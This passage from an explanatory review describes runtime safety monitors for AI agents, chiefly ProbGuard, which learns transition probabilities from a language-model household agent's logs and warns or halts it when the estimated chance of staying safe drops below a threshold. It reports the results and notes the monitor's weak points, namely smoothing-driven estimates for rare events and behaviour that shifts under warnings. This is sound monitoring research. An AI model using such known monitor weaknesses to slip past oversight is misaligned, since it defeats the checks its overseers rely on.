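Scarbro and Mangal also compare their shield with an earlier one that records only which readings are possible in which states. That shield never allows an unsafe action, but it can be too cautious to use. If the network can occasionally mistake any state for any other, every reading leaves every state possible, and few actions are safe in all of them. Using probabilities makes their shield more useful but slower, and the version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest test models.

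### A model learned from a language-model agent's logs

Some agents have no physical model, because a large language model chooses their actions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates transition probabilities from the logs of such agents. One of its tests uses a simulated household agent controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. A program counts the transitions between states in logs of the agent's behavior and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, which has no choice of action because the probabilities already include how the agent acts. While the agent works, a monitor calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this chance is below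 a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions. For example, with a threshold of 0.9, the monitor adds a warning if the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on and the chance of staying safe is 0.86.

With warnings, unsafe behaviour fell by 65 per cent, and the agent completed tasks at 80 per cent of its original rate. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but it completed fewer tasks than with warnings.

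The method deals with unseen transitions by adding 1 to the count of every transition the experts consider possible. If the agent has been in a state 184 times and four transitions are possible from there, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5 per cent. If the agent has been there only once, that transition gets 1/5. So for rare events, the estimate depends more on the added 1 than on the data. Transitions that the experts rule out get a probability of zero, which is the same assumption about possible transitions that Brorholt and Galesloot make.

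Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on self-driving software, with only 30 recorded runs per scenario. They say this is far too few to certify the estimates, but they wanted to see whether the warnings were still useful. With a threshold that caused no false alarms, the warnings came up to 16 seconds before a violation. But the probabilities describe how one agent behaved in the logs. A different language model would behave differently, and so might the same agent once it starts to receive warnings.
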